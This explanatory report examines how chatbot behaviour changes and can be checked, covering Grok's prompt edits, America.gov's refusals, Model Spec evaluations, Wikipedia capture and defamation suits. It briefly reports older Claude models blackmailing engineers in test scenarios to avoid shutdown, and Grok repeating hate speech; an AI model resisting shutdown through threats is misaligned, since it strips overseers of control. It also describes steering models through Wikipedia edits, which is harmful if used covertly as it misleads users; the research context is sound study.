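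| Retrieval | Minutes to days | Users whose questions trigger a search | The cited pages, but rarely the settings | Restore the old settings |
| Specification | Immediate on paper, often months in practice | Nobody, until training or a prompt follows | The full text, if it is public | Restore the old rule, then retrain if models have learned the new one |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Users of every product on the new model | Perhaps a release note | Return to the old model |

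A developer that accepts a challenge could edit the prompt as a stopgap and include the change in its next round of training. Prompt edits can go badly wrong, as xAI's experience with Grok shows, but they are easy to withdraw.

### Grok, from a complaint about ballots to "white genocide"

Outsiders got Grok's answers changed as early as August 2024. Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in many US states, wrote to Elon Musk that Grok had given false information about ballot deadlines. They wanted Grok to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. Fortune (2024) reports that X instead had Grok direct users to Vote.gov before answering. The complaint was about a checkable fact, and it came from officials a company would find hard to ignore.

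The next well-known change came from inside xAI, where someone altered the prompt of the Grok bot on X in the early hours of May 14, 2025. Grok began raising the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement that IT-Online reprinted, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made the edit got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources.

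xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and invited the public to comment on every change. It never released the altered prompt from May, though, which kept Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, from using it to test their method for detecting political steering.

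### July 2025

The published prompts let outsiders rerun a chatbot under its old instructions, which is normally impossible. The Decoder reports that The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using xAI's prompts from different dates. The questions came from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago.

One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016. Under the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. In June, a user on X complained that Grok had described right-wing violence as deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the July 4 weekend, xAI instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".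 The new instructions also told Grok to assume that some media information was biased (Fortune, 2025). Under the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

This complaint succeeded within weeks, though no one published an assessment of the studies on each side. A Wikipedia editor who wanted the same change would have needed reliable sources for it.

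On July 8 Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI took the bot offline temporarily, apologised and removed the instructions it held responsible. It found them by running ablations, removing lines from the prompt to see whether the bad behaviour stopped. In these lines, which Willison (2025) quotes, xAI described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct and instructed it to match the tone of the post it was answering and reply like a human. According to xAI, the lines led Grok to go along with whatever users in a thread had written, including hate speech.

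These words differ from the ones xAI had added over the holiday weekend. The company traced these to outdated code, separate from the language model, that had been active for 16 hours. If that account is right, the published prompt omitted some of what Grok received, and someone checking GitHub on July 8 could have missed the lines responsible. Many observers instead blamed the "politically incorrect" instruction. Only xAI could run the ablations, so outsiders have no good way to settle the question.

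xAI edited Grok's instructions again on July 11, telling it not to "blindly trust" secondary sources such as the mainstream media, and on July 15 it restored an earlier prompt that allowed politically incorrect answers. Grok's answers changed just as quickly. On July 8 it said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", and three days later it recognised only two. That summer a user asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. According to WUSF (2025), Grok first answered misinformation and disinformation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of Musk's concerns.

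But by July 11 the edits had shifted more than half of the answers in the Times test to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData (2025). A company that edits a prompt to correct one answer should therefore expect other answers to change, some possibly in the wrong direction.

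Some of Grok's behaviour that month came from what it found in searches. When users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. SpaceDaily reports that when one user asked it to name in one word whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, it read Musk's posts before responding. In tests by the news agency AFP, Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions. When Grok searched for its own surname, it found the "MechaHitler" joke and repeated it. xAI added a line to the prompt instead of blocking the pages. The line required answers to come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok (Willison, 2025).

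*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study of what people think of system prompts, uses the Grok edits as an example of how much can change in a week. It points out that users of most chatbots can't see such changes.

### Grok's answers in 2026

A year later, Grok's answers on abortion had changed again, this time between two releases of the model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used scripted users who revealed their politics through small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The study tested Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (strongly against legal abortion) to 10 (strongly for it).

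Grok 3 avoided taking a position at first. When it took one, it tended to agree with the user, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 still moved towards conservative users' views, averaging 0.83 with the most strongly conservative, but its answers to strongly liberal users scored between 3.9 and 4.7. It was also more willing than Grok 3 to answer conservatives.

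A simple average would have hidden this. If refusals count as 5, the midpoint, the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its few answers swing from 9 all the way to 1. Its average moves only from 5.4 to 4.6:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6

The Grok 3 conversations were not part of the preregistered study, and some of the averages come from very few answers. Timoneda also can't tell whether xAI intended the shift or caused it by accident while training for something else. The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved the February conversations, and nobody can repeat it because xAI no longer offers Grok 3.

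### America.gov

The US government launched a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. It helps people find federal services and draws on more than 29,000 official sources, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). It runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. On its first day, it contradicted Donald Trump by answering that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election and that official sources showed no fraud large enough to change the result.

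*Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the site's answers changed while Trump was still speaking at the launch event. The site began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions", and gave the same reply when asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies.

The chatbot's answers varied the next day. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) reports asking the question at about 9:15 a.m., when the chatbot refused to provide "political commentary". It told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won, and gave another in Florida different responses depending on how the question was worded. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting the original answers again. AFP found that the chatbot had meanwhile kept correcting Trump on other subjects, such as the claim that inflation under Biden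 was the worst ever (*US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump*, The Straits Times, 2026).

In its headline on the Weissert story, Fortune blamed the White House for the refusals. AFP said it was unclear whether the administration had changed any settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information. The General Services Administration (GSA) did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails. No public record seems to show that anyone ordered a change.

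Innocent explanations are possible. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that questions about the 2020 election may be close to the threshold of what the model treats as too political, so chance determines each response. Gemini and Grok may also have different thresholds, and the site can reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, accepted that chance could be responsible but added that someone could have shaped the guardrails to suit the president or the party.

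Chance alone doesn't easily explain why refusals appeared during the launch event, on several subjects that embarrass Trump. A hurried edit to the prompt, later withdrawn or softened, would fit the reports at least as well, but so would an original instruction against political commentary that two models applied unevenly. If this were a Wikipedia article, its history page would quickly settle the question. For America.gov, the GSA would have to release the dated prompts and settings.

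The refusals were a poor answer in any case, because the winner of the 2020 election is a settled fact, and refusing to state it on a government site makes it look like a matter of opinion.

### Why models depart from their specification

Grok and America.gov changed through quick edits. When a company instead revises its specification and retrains its model, the new rule may not produce the new behaviour. One reason, mentioned earlier, is that training can lag behind a new version of the Model Spec. Another, given by OpenAI and especially relevant to a challenge, is that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

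For example, suppose OpenAI trains a model to present both sides of assisted dying. The model might learn to be fair on disputed moral questions, or it might just learn to write "supporters argue" and "opponents argue" whenever the words "assisted dying" appear. It would pass a test that uses the words "assisted dying" either way, but only the first lesson would help someone who asks whether a dying parent should be allowed to "end things on her own terms".

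In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of tests to find such gaps. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents the tests as a way to measure how well models follow the Spec. They cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible, with a few representative examples for each. One model answers the examples and a second judges whether each answer complies, which gives a compliance rate for each part of the Spec. The tests also help OpenAI check whether models interpret the Spec as the company intended.

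OpenAI's newer models score higher than its older ones. The company attributes most of the difference to real improvement and a little to having judged the older models by rules written after their release.

The tests are of limited use to someone with a particular complaint. A run from February 2026 contained 587 examples for the whole Spec, which leaves very few for any one rule and possibly none on assisted dying. A model could score high on truth-seeking and still have a clear slant on one subject. The tests also check only whether a model follows the rules, so they can't help someone who thinks a rule is unfair. After a successful challenge, though, a developer could add examples of the disputed question to its tests and run them on every new model.

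Some researchers want people outside the companies to do this kind of checking. *SpecEval* (2025) audits whether models follow their developers' published rules, and cites the flattering version of GPT-4o as a case where training produced behaviour the Spec prohibited. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how they make models follow their specifications and how far they succeed.

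### How far training carries over

In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested when trained behaviour spreads to new situations. Older Claude models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training the model on many scenarios like the test brought blackmail close to zero on the test but did not improve the model's scores on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, still misbehaved in situations very different from those in its training.

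The researchers got better results by training a model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model itself never faced the dilemma, so the training was quite unlike the test. According to a summary by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), about 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of advice improved the test score as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios, and the advice improved behaviour more on the separate audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut the misbehaviour by more than a factor of three.

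These experiments didn't test political slant, so we can only guess that the same pattern holds there. If it does, a company that responds to a challenge by training on the challenger's own examples will probably fix those examples and little else. Training the model on why a fair answer covers both sides is more likely to carry over to questions nobody listed, including some where the company wanted no change. For example, a model that learns to be more even-handed about assisted dying could also become more even-handed about vaccines, which would be false balance.

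### How an outsider can check a promised change

Suppose the developer promises the woman who tested 400 speeches on assisted dying that it will correct the slant. Before the model changes, she has to plan how she will check the correction. She also needs to save the old model's full answers, because she can't query it once the company withdraws it.

She should also measure again just before the change. People complain about the worst result they find, and a result that was partly bad luck will tend to look better the second time even if nobody has fixed anything. After the change, her raters should score old and new speeches mixed together, without knowing which are which.

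She could learn most of what she wants to know from four sets of 40 requests. The first is her original set. The second contains paraphrases and new requests on the same subject, which she keeps from the developer so that nobody can train on them. The third covers related questions, such as whether doctors may refuse to take part. The fourth covers a subject that the developer didn't promise to change, such as gun control. The figures below are invented. Each gap is the average difference between the two sides' speeches in ratings on her seven-point scale, and a positive gap favours the more liberal side.

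| Requests | Gap before | Gap after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| Paraphrases and new requests | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Related questions | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gun control | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |

If the changes for individual requests have a standard deviation of 1.1, the margin of error on each average change is:

2.02 × 1.1/√40 = 0.35

The improvement on the original requests is therefore larger than chance would easily produce. Chance could easily produce the 0.1 improvement on the new requests, so the fix looks narrow. The model has also become more slanted on gun control, which she would have missed if she had rerun only her first test. If she tested many unrelated subjects, she would need a stricter threshold, because about one in twenty would cross this one by chance.

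How she writes the prompts also matters. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) compared prompts made from a template with prompts an AI model wrote from scratch. On both GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3, the templated prompts tended to produce more polarised answers. She should use the same method before and after the change, because otherwise a difference in the answers may come from her prompts rather than the model. Ideally, she would use both methods each time.

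She also has to count refusals separately. A model that stops writing speeches about assisted dying shows no gap between the sides, but only because it no longer helps either. Timoneda suggests reporting how many users get an answer, whether their politics affect their chance of getting one, and whether their politics affect the position the model takes. Finally, she should test the app as well as the API, or she may miss a fix the company made in the app's system prompt.

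### Watching for changes that nobody announced

Running 160 requests and paying raters is too expensive to do every week. Kröger and Barkett propose a cheaper alarm, adapted from a method for detecting whether someone has copied a system prompt:

1. Ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions several times each, and save the answers.
2. Ask the same questions again later.
3. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are.
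4. For each question, shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random into two batches, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.

If the real batches are less similar than nearly all the shuffled ones, the chatbot has probably changed. For example, if only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.003.

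The researchers tried this on system prompts they had altered to make a model sympathetic to a religion or a conspiracy theory. In the conspiracy experiment, they instructed the model to hide its belief and asked only general political questions. The test was right in 95–100% of cases across three models. They also rewrote Grok 4's real prompt to favour a conservative Christian outlook, and the test flagged all 37 comparisons where the prompts differed and none of the 13 where they were the same.

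But the alarm is too sensitive. Even a typo in a system prompt can set it off, and it doesn't show which way the answers moved or whether anyone would mind. Kröger and Barkett tested it only on prompt edits, so it may work less well for retraining or changes in retrieval. Someone who ran it on America.gov from the first hour could have ruled out chance as an innocent explanation for the shift in answers, but couldn't have used it to find out who was responsible.

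## Capture by organised minorities

xAI could change Grok's answers because it owns the model. When a company or a community lets outsiders decide instead, an organised group may take over the procedure and use it for its own ends. This is capture, and it doesn't require a majority. On Croatian Wikipedia, a few administrators kept control for about ten years.

### Croatian Wikipedia, 2011 to 2020

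People who speak Croatian, Serbian or Bosnian can mostly understand one another. Wikipedia opened a joint Serbo-Croatian edition in January 2002, but by February 2003 each of the three languages also had its own edition.

*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) uses interviews with editors to reconstruct how a small group took control of Croatian Wikipedia. The founders became less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second group of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was almost the only active "bureaucrat", a user who can appoint administrators. Another built a personal following, ran private chat groups on Discord and Telegram, and got friends into key positions. Two became checkusers, who can see the IP addresses behind accounts and use them to catch people with several accounts. One interviewee said that a checkuser later fabricated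 this data to defend against accusations.

The group rewrote history in favour of the Croatian far right. Jasenovac was a concentration and extermination camp run by the Ustaše, the fascists who governed Croatia during the Second World War. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave known deniers' much lower victim counts the same weight as those of historians. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) reports that the administrators also played down UN war crimes convictions from the wars of the 1990s.

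Editors who objected had their changes reverted or their accounts blocked. An administrator blocked one editor who pointed out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Another editor, who wrote about LGBT subjects, had their edits repeatedly deleted over points of style. The edition had no written policy on blocking and no procedure for removing an administrator. Many people left, which made the group's position more secure.

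Elections didn't help either. An administrator called Kubura used fake accounts to manipulate discussions and elections, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

Editors had been complaining since about 2007, and newspapers since 2010. In 2013 editors took the matter to Meta-Wiki, where Wikipedia's editions discuss issues they share, but the group stayed in power for another seven years. Volunteers removed many of the administrators in 2020, and a second discussion on Meta-Wiki ended that November with Kubura banned from every edition. New administrators began rewriting the articles, and some people who had left came back.

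The Wikimedia Foundation then hired an outside expert, whose anonymous report came out in June 2021. The expert called the long failure of the Meta-Wiki procedure a "significant weakness" in how Wikipedia governs itself, and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, told Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks.

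### Why the Croatian edition fell

Kharazian and colleagues compared the Croatian edition of Wikipedia with related editions and proposed that three conditions together made capture possible. The first was the edition's value as a target. The Croatian and Serbian editions each reached about 4 million devices a month, against 2 million for the Serbo-Croatian edition and 1 million for the Bosnian one, and nationalist stories appealed more to their readers than to readers of the Serbo-Croatian edition. This could explain why nobody captured the two smaller editions, but not why nobody captured the Serbian one.

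The researchers credit early openness and formal rules for the Serbian edition's resistance to capture. One of its founders recalled giving administrator rights to anyone who stayed for a month, and bureaucrat rights after two. The edition ended up with a mixture of liberals and right-wingers, and neither side could take over the senior positions. It also had a written procedure for removing administrators, and only people with some recent edits and an account at least three months old could vote on a removal. In the Croatian edition, rights depended on friendship with the people in charge.

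The study draws on 15 interviews, which show how insiders think the takeover worked. Readers can check some of their account because old versions of the rule pages are public. But the study can't establish that the three conditions caused the outcome. Only two editions were similar enough to compare, and the Serbian one also had more people to resist a takeover, with about 318 active editors a month against 181. The interviewees already knew the outcome, and the founder who credited open recruitment was describing their own policy. Two former administrators accused of leading the takeover never replied to the researchers. The lack of rules may also have partly resulted from capture, since administrators who abuse their powers have little reason to write rules against abuse.

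More recent events have made the comparison less clear. On March 30, 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation banned six administrators and highly active editors of the Serbian edition from all its projects. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that most outside media took the six for an ultranationalist group. But an experienced Serbian editor told the three writers that the six had no apparent connection to each other and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The Foundation published no reasons for the bans. If the six did work together, the Serbian edition was less resilient than Kharazian and colleagues believed.

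### The Holocaust in Poland on English Wikipedia

English Wikipedia has detailed rules and far more editors, so a small group would struggle to capture the whole site. Such a group might still dominate a subject that few other people follow. *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023) accuses a group of editors of doing this to the history of the Holocaust in Poland.

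The two historians examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion pages and other records. They concluded that the group exaggerated how much Poles had helped Jews, played down Polish antisemitism and blamed Jews for their own persecution. For example, one article stated that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number at about 800, and later historians have lowered it.

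Some of the evidence in "Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust" is weaker than the rest. The editors it names wrote 67% of Wikipedia's article "History of the Jews in Poland", but that figure counts characters and doesn't show how much of the text is wrong. Another article falsely claimed for 15 years that the Germans had killed 200,000 people in a Warsaw camp with gas chambers. One of the named editors created that article in 2004, but the claim may have lasted because nobody checked it rather than because a group defended it.

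The voting records are stronger evidence. In August 2021 an editor wanted to add three sentences about a Polish law that made it harder for Holocaust survivors to reclaim property. Eleven of the eighteen people who took part in the request for comment opposed the addition. Grabowski and Klein link seven of those eleven to the group or to a secret mailing list, exposed in 2009, whose members had backed one another in disputes. Without those seven, the count would have been four against and as many as seven in favour.

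The accused editors reject the charge of distortion. In the disputes, they gave ordinary editorial reasons. Piotrus objected that the three sentences presented only the survivors' grievances, and Volunteer Marek objected that the law didn't affect the survivors' claims. Either objection could be fair, so the case against the group depends on the pattern across many disputes. Grabowski also has a personal stake in the wider conflict. He has been sued over his work, and he and Klein attribute the lawsuit to organisations acting for the Polish government.

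The Arbitration Committee opened a case in response to the essay but, as usual, judged only the editors' conduct. In May 2023 it barred three people from the subject. JTA reports that two of them, including Volunteer Marek, faced accusations of distorting history, while the third had tried to correct the distortions but had been uncivil. The committee also blocked another of the named editors for using a second account. A majority voted against banning Volunteer Marek from the whole site, despite finding repeated violations.

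The committee also made a new rule about sources, which Bri (2023) describes in *Final decision in "World War II and the history of Jews in Poland"*. If someone removes a source that is not a scholarly article, an academic book or an article from a reputable institution, nobody may restore it without first getting agreement. Klein criticised the committee for avoiding questions of content, but this rule comes close to deciding them. It would have made the Warsaw claim much easier to remove if its source wasn't scholarly. The rule does less to stop editors from misrepresenting reliable books, which Grabowski and Klein also allege. Editors must also agree on which institutions are reputable. Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, for example, employs more than 2,500 people, but Grabowski and Klein accuse it of working to clear the country's name.

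### Who decides what counts as policy

A group can also gain lasting influence by writing the rules before most people arrive. On Wikipedia, a box at the top of a rule's page labels it as a policy, a guideline or only advice. For *Templates and sovereignty*, Steve Jankowski and three colleagues traced how 15 important rules got their labels over 15 years. They found that a very small number of editors decided which pages had the authority of policy. These editors held votes and discussions, but too few people took part to represent the community.

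Many of English Wikipedia's core policies existed by the end of 2005, when it had about 600,000 registered accounts. By the end of 2023 it had 46.5 million, and the rule pages now change very little, so most editors work under rules they had no part in making.

This isn't capture like the Croatian case, since other editors could have objected to the labels and many may have agreed with them. But the finding matters for model specifications, where someone also decides which rules users can't override.

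### How a captured article can reach a model

Developers train models on Wikipedia and often give it extra weight. A model trained on a 2019 copy of the Croatian edition would have learned from an article that called Jasenovac a labour camp. Correcting the article later wouldn't have changed that model. A chatbot that searches the web could have repeated the false claim on the day someone added it.

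Nobody seems to have measured how the Croatian articles affected models. *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026) examines a much milder case, in which a volunteer group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians made 125 edits to 115 pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains and politicians.

The researchers further trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on 118 passages from these edits and 118 random passages from other Wikipedia articles. They then used MAGIC, a method that works backwards through the training, to estimate how much worse the model would predict a question's text if it had been trained without a given passage. They repeated this five times with the passages in different orders.

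For 80 questions about animal welfare, the ten most influential passages came from the volunteers' edits every time. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, only four to six of the top ten did, which is about what chance would produce. A simpler method, used on an 8B-parameter model, compared the edits with other sections of the same articles and gave a weaker result in the same direction. The edits made up 68% of the top five passages for animal welfare questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

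The researchers also trained one copy of the small model on the edits alone and another on the random passages alone. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On animal welfare text, the first copy scored 8.4, which was 32% lower than the second copy's 12.4 and 29% lower than the original model's 11.9. The researchers call the test text "held-out" in the abstract, meaning that the model hadn't trained on it, but they describe no separate test set in the methods section. Some of the gain may come from the model having trained on the same passages.

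These results show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text on the subject. The researchers didn't compare the volunteers' text with animal welfare text by other people, so the results don't show whether the volunteers' choice of emphasis mattered. The researchers also measured the model's predictions, not what a chatbot tells its users.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the edits have nevertheless already shaped the largest models. They estimate that moving from a small model to a large one dilutes the effect by a factor of only about 1.7, because developers repeat Wikipedia's text during training:

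15 trillion tokens / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion tokens) ≈ 1.7

But this compares the original training of two models, whereas in the experiment the edits made up half of the passages used for extra training. If the 118 passages averaged 200 tokens each (an invented figure) and a large model saw each one nine times, they would make up 212,400 of its 15 trillion training tokens, or about 0.0000014%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about commercial chatbots.

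The study's authors also have an interest in finding a large effect. Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and Brazilek works for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. They disclose ties to animal welfare organisations and recommend Wikipedia editing to campaigners as a cheap way to influence AI.

### Advocacy and manipulation

Brazilek and colleagues describe the 125 edits as factual and within Wikipedia's rules. The most influential ones gave concrete details, such as a restaurant chain's promise to stop using eggs from caged hens and a charity's complaint about slow progress. Readers of an article about the chain may well want to know such details.

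The edits could still give animal welfare too much space across 115 pages, even if every sentence is true. Anyone who thinks they do can raise the question of due weight on the talk page. The volunteers' strong motive and the fact that they organised don't settle that question.

Advocacy becomes manipulation when a group deceives the people it is trying to persuade or stops them from answering. Misquoting a source, voting through fake accounts and blocking critics all qualify. A charity that asks a thousand members to complain about a chatbot's answers on factory farming is only campaigning, if the members are real and the charity doesn't hide its role. The developer should judge their argument as it would if one person had made it.

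### How a group could capture challenges to a model

Suppose an AI company invites comments on how its model should discuss assisted dying. A campaign can cheaply use a model to write 10,000 comments, each worded differently. If staff spend two minutes on each, reading them all takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Someone who submitted evidence from testing 400 speeches on the subject might wait months for anyone to read it.

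The company could have a model group the comments by argument, so that 10,000 comments making the same six points count as six points. But the model might overlook an unusual objection, and it would be summarising complaints about itself. Banning AI-written comments would be hard to enforce and would exclude people who need help writing in a second language. English Wikipedia banned most AI-written article text in March 2026, partly to save volunteers from cleaning it up, but it still lets editors use AI to translate and to do basic copyediting of their own writing.

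Fake accounts do the most damage where the company counts votes or picks panel members from a list of volunteers. They also make a position look more popular than it is, which can discourage real opponents from continuing.

A professional lobby can get its way without faking anything, by outlasting volunteers. In April 2021 a Wikipedia editor added a paragraph on the views of Jan Żaryn, a Polish historian and politician, and on newspapers' criticism of them. Another editor, with the username Volunteer Marek, deleted it, saying it made the article an attack page. Three editors spent the next three months on new drafts, a complaint to administrators and a five-part request for comment. According to Grabowski and Klein, the article ended up worse than before, because it now repeated Żaryn's claims without most of the criticism. A lobby's paid staff could keep up such a dispute for years.

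Deadlines and limits on the length of submissions would reduce this advantage. A company could also refuse to reopen a decision without new evidence, but that would protect a bad decision if the lobby won the first round.

### Defences and their costs

Identity checks stop one person from posing as fifty, but they don't stop fifty real people from coordinating, and they can put participants in danger. In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users in mainland China over infiltration of Chinese Wikipedia. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021), a Foundation official warned that people with access to personal information could face extortion or persecution if they were identifiable. An AI company could have an independent body confirm that each participant is a different real person, without passing on names. That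 body should have no part in the decisions, since the Croatian group controlled the people who were supposed to detect fake accounts.

Random selection works less well when a campaign's supporters are more likely than other people to accept the invitation. Suppose a campaign has 300 supporters in a pool of 10,000 people, and the company draws a panel of 25 at random. If everyone accepts, the expected number of supporters is 0.75, and the chance of drawing five or more is below 0.1%. If every supporter would accept but only 10% of the others would, the willing people are 300 supporters and 970 others. Supporters then make up 24% of the willing, and a panel of 25 would have about six. Paying people to take part would help, because more of those without strong views would accept. Even a representative panel can be misled if a lobby supplies most of what it reads.

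Term limits would have forced out the Croatian administrators, but their friends might have replaced them. Turnover can also give a group the chance to take over, as it did on the Croatian edition, where the takeover began when the founders gradually left. Experienced administrators are also hard to replace. The Serbian edition has only ten active administrators, and English Wikipedia's count fell to a record low of 411 in April 2026, as Bluerasberry and colleagues report. A small community may do better to let members make an administrator stand for re-election at any time, a rule that an interviewee described to Kharazian and colleagues.

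Outside review can work when a group controls every local procedure. It helped end the Croatian case, but only after editors had complained for more than a decade. The Foundation may have had good reasons to keep its evidence for the Serbian bans private, but other editors can't tell whether it removed a harmful group or punished people unfairly. A reviewer of an AI company's decisions could protect witnesses and still publish which rule someone broke and what kind of evidence proved it. The company shouldn't be able to choose or dismiss the reviewer on its own.

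Public logs take little effort to keep, and they make the other defences easier to check. Grabowski and Klein could count votes and trace sentences to their authors only because Wikipedia keeps these records. Logs don't capture private coordination, though, and the mailing list was exposed in 2009 only because emails leaked. Logs also help only if the people reading them have the power to act. Croatian Wikipedia's page histories were public throughout the takeover, but for years the editors who complained couldn't remove the administrators.

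## Courts, regulators and government pressure

Someone who gets no answer from an AI company can turn to a court or a regulator. A court can order the company to pay damages or stop repeating a claim, and a regulator can investigate the company or suspend its product. But the laws people have used against chatbots so far mostly protect individuals and businesses from false statements about themselves, so they do little for someone who thinks a model is unfair on a public question.

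### Starbuck's settlement with Meta

Defamation is a false statement of fact, made to at least one other person, that damages someone's reputation. In August 2024 Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, saw a screenshot in which Meta's chatbot placed him at the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Starbuck says he was in Tennessee that day. *Robby Starbuck files defamation lawsuit against Meta* (Parvini, 2025) reports that a Harley-Davidson dealership had posted the screenshot while he was campaigning against Harley-Davidson.

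Starbuck asked Meta to retract the claims, find the cause and add safeguards. In April 2025 he sued for more than $5 million, alleging that Meta had let the false answers continue for months and then removed his name from the chatbot's written answers. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, apologised and admitted that the company's fix hadn't addressed the underlying problem.

The two sides settled that August. Under the settlement, Starbuck became a consultant to Meta's Product Policy team, helping it reduce political bias and made-up claims in its models, according to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*. Duffy reports in *Right-wing activist Robby Starbuck joins Meta as an AI advisor* that Meta wouldn't discuss the financial terms, or say whether it was paying him for the advice or had other similar advisers.

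A court is very unlikely to have ordered this, because Starbuck's legal claim was about false statements, while the settlement gave him a say in how Meta's models treat political questions for everyone. The joint statement contained no promise to publish his proposals or Meta's response to them, and it offered nobody with opposing views a similar role. Starbuck could reply that conservatives needed a voice in the process, since Meta itself had written that leading models historically leaned left on debated topics.

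### Starbuck and Wolf River against Google

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google over 22 answers from its AI products, which included invented accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. Google doesn't contend that any of them are true. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge considered only whether Starbuck could conceivably win if his allegations were true, so the decision doesn't establish that Google defamed him. For this motion, Google had also agreed to assume that an AI model's answer can be defamatory.

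The parties treat Starbuck as a public figure, so he will have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or showed reckless disregard for whether they were true. His best evidence may be the warnings he gave before the first of the 22 answers. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. In an earlier case, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after finding no evidence that anyone at the company could have known the disputed answer would probably be false.

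Political bias comes into the case as a possible motive. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI generated an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and another that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he can't rely on these admissions while claiming that the AI habitually produces falsehoods. Adams let both allegations stand for now, because the AI might conceivably be able to review its own design.

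The confessions are weak evidence, since chatbots often make up answers about how they work and a leading question can produce almost any admission. Google's internal records would be much better evidence. The case can now proceed to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other, so Starbuck may learn details of Google's training that outside testers can't.

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. Some had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No such lawsuit existed. Deccan Herald's *Who pays when AI is wrong* reports that the company tried Google's correction tools without success before suing Google in March 2025.

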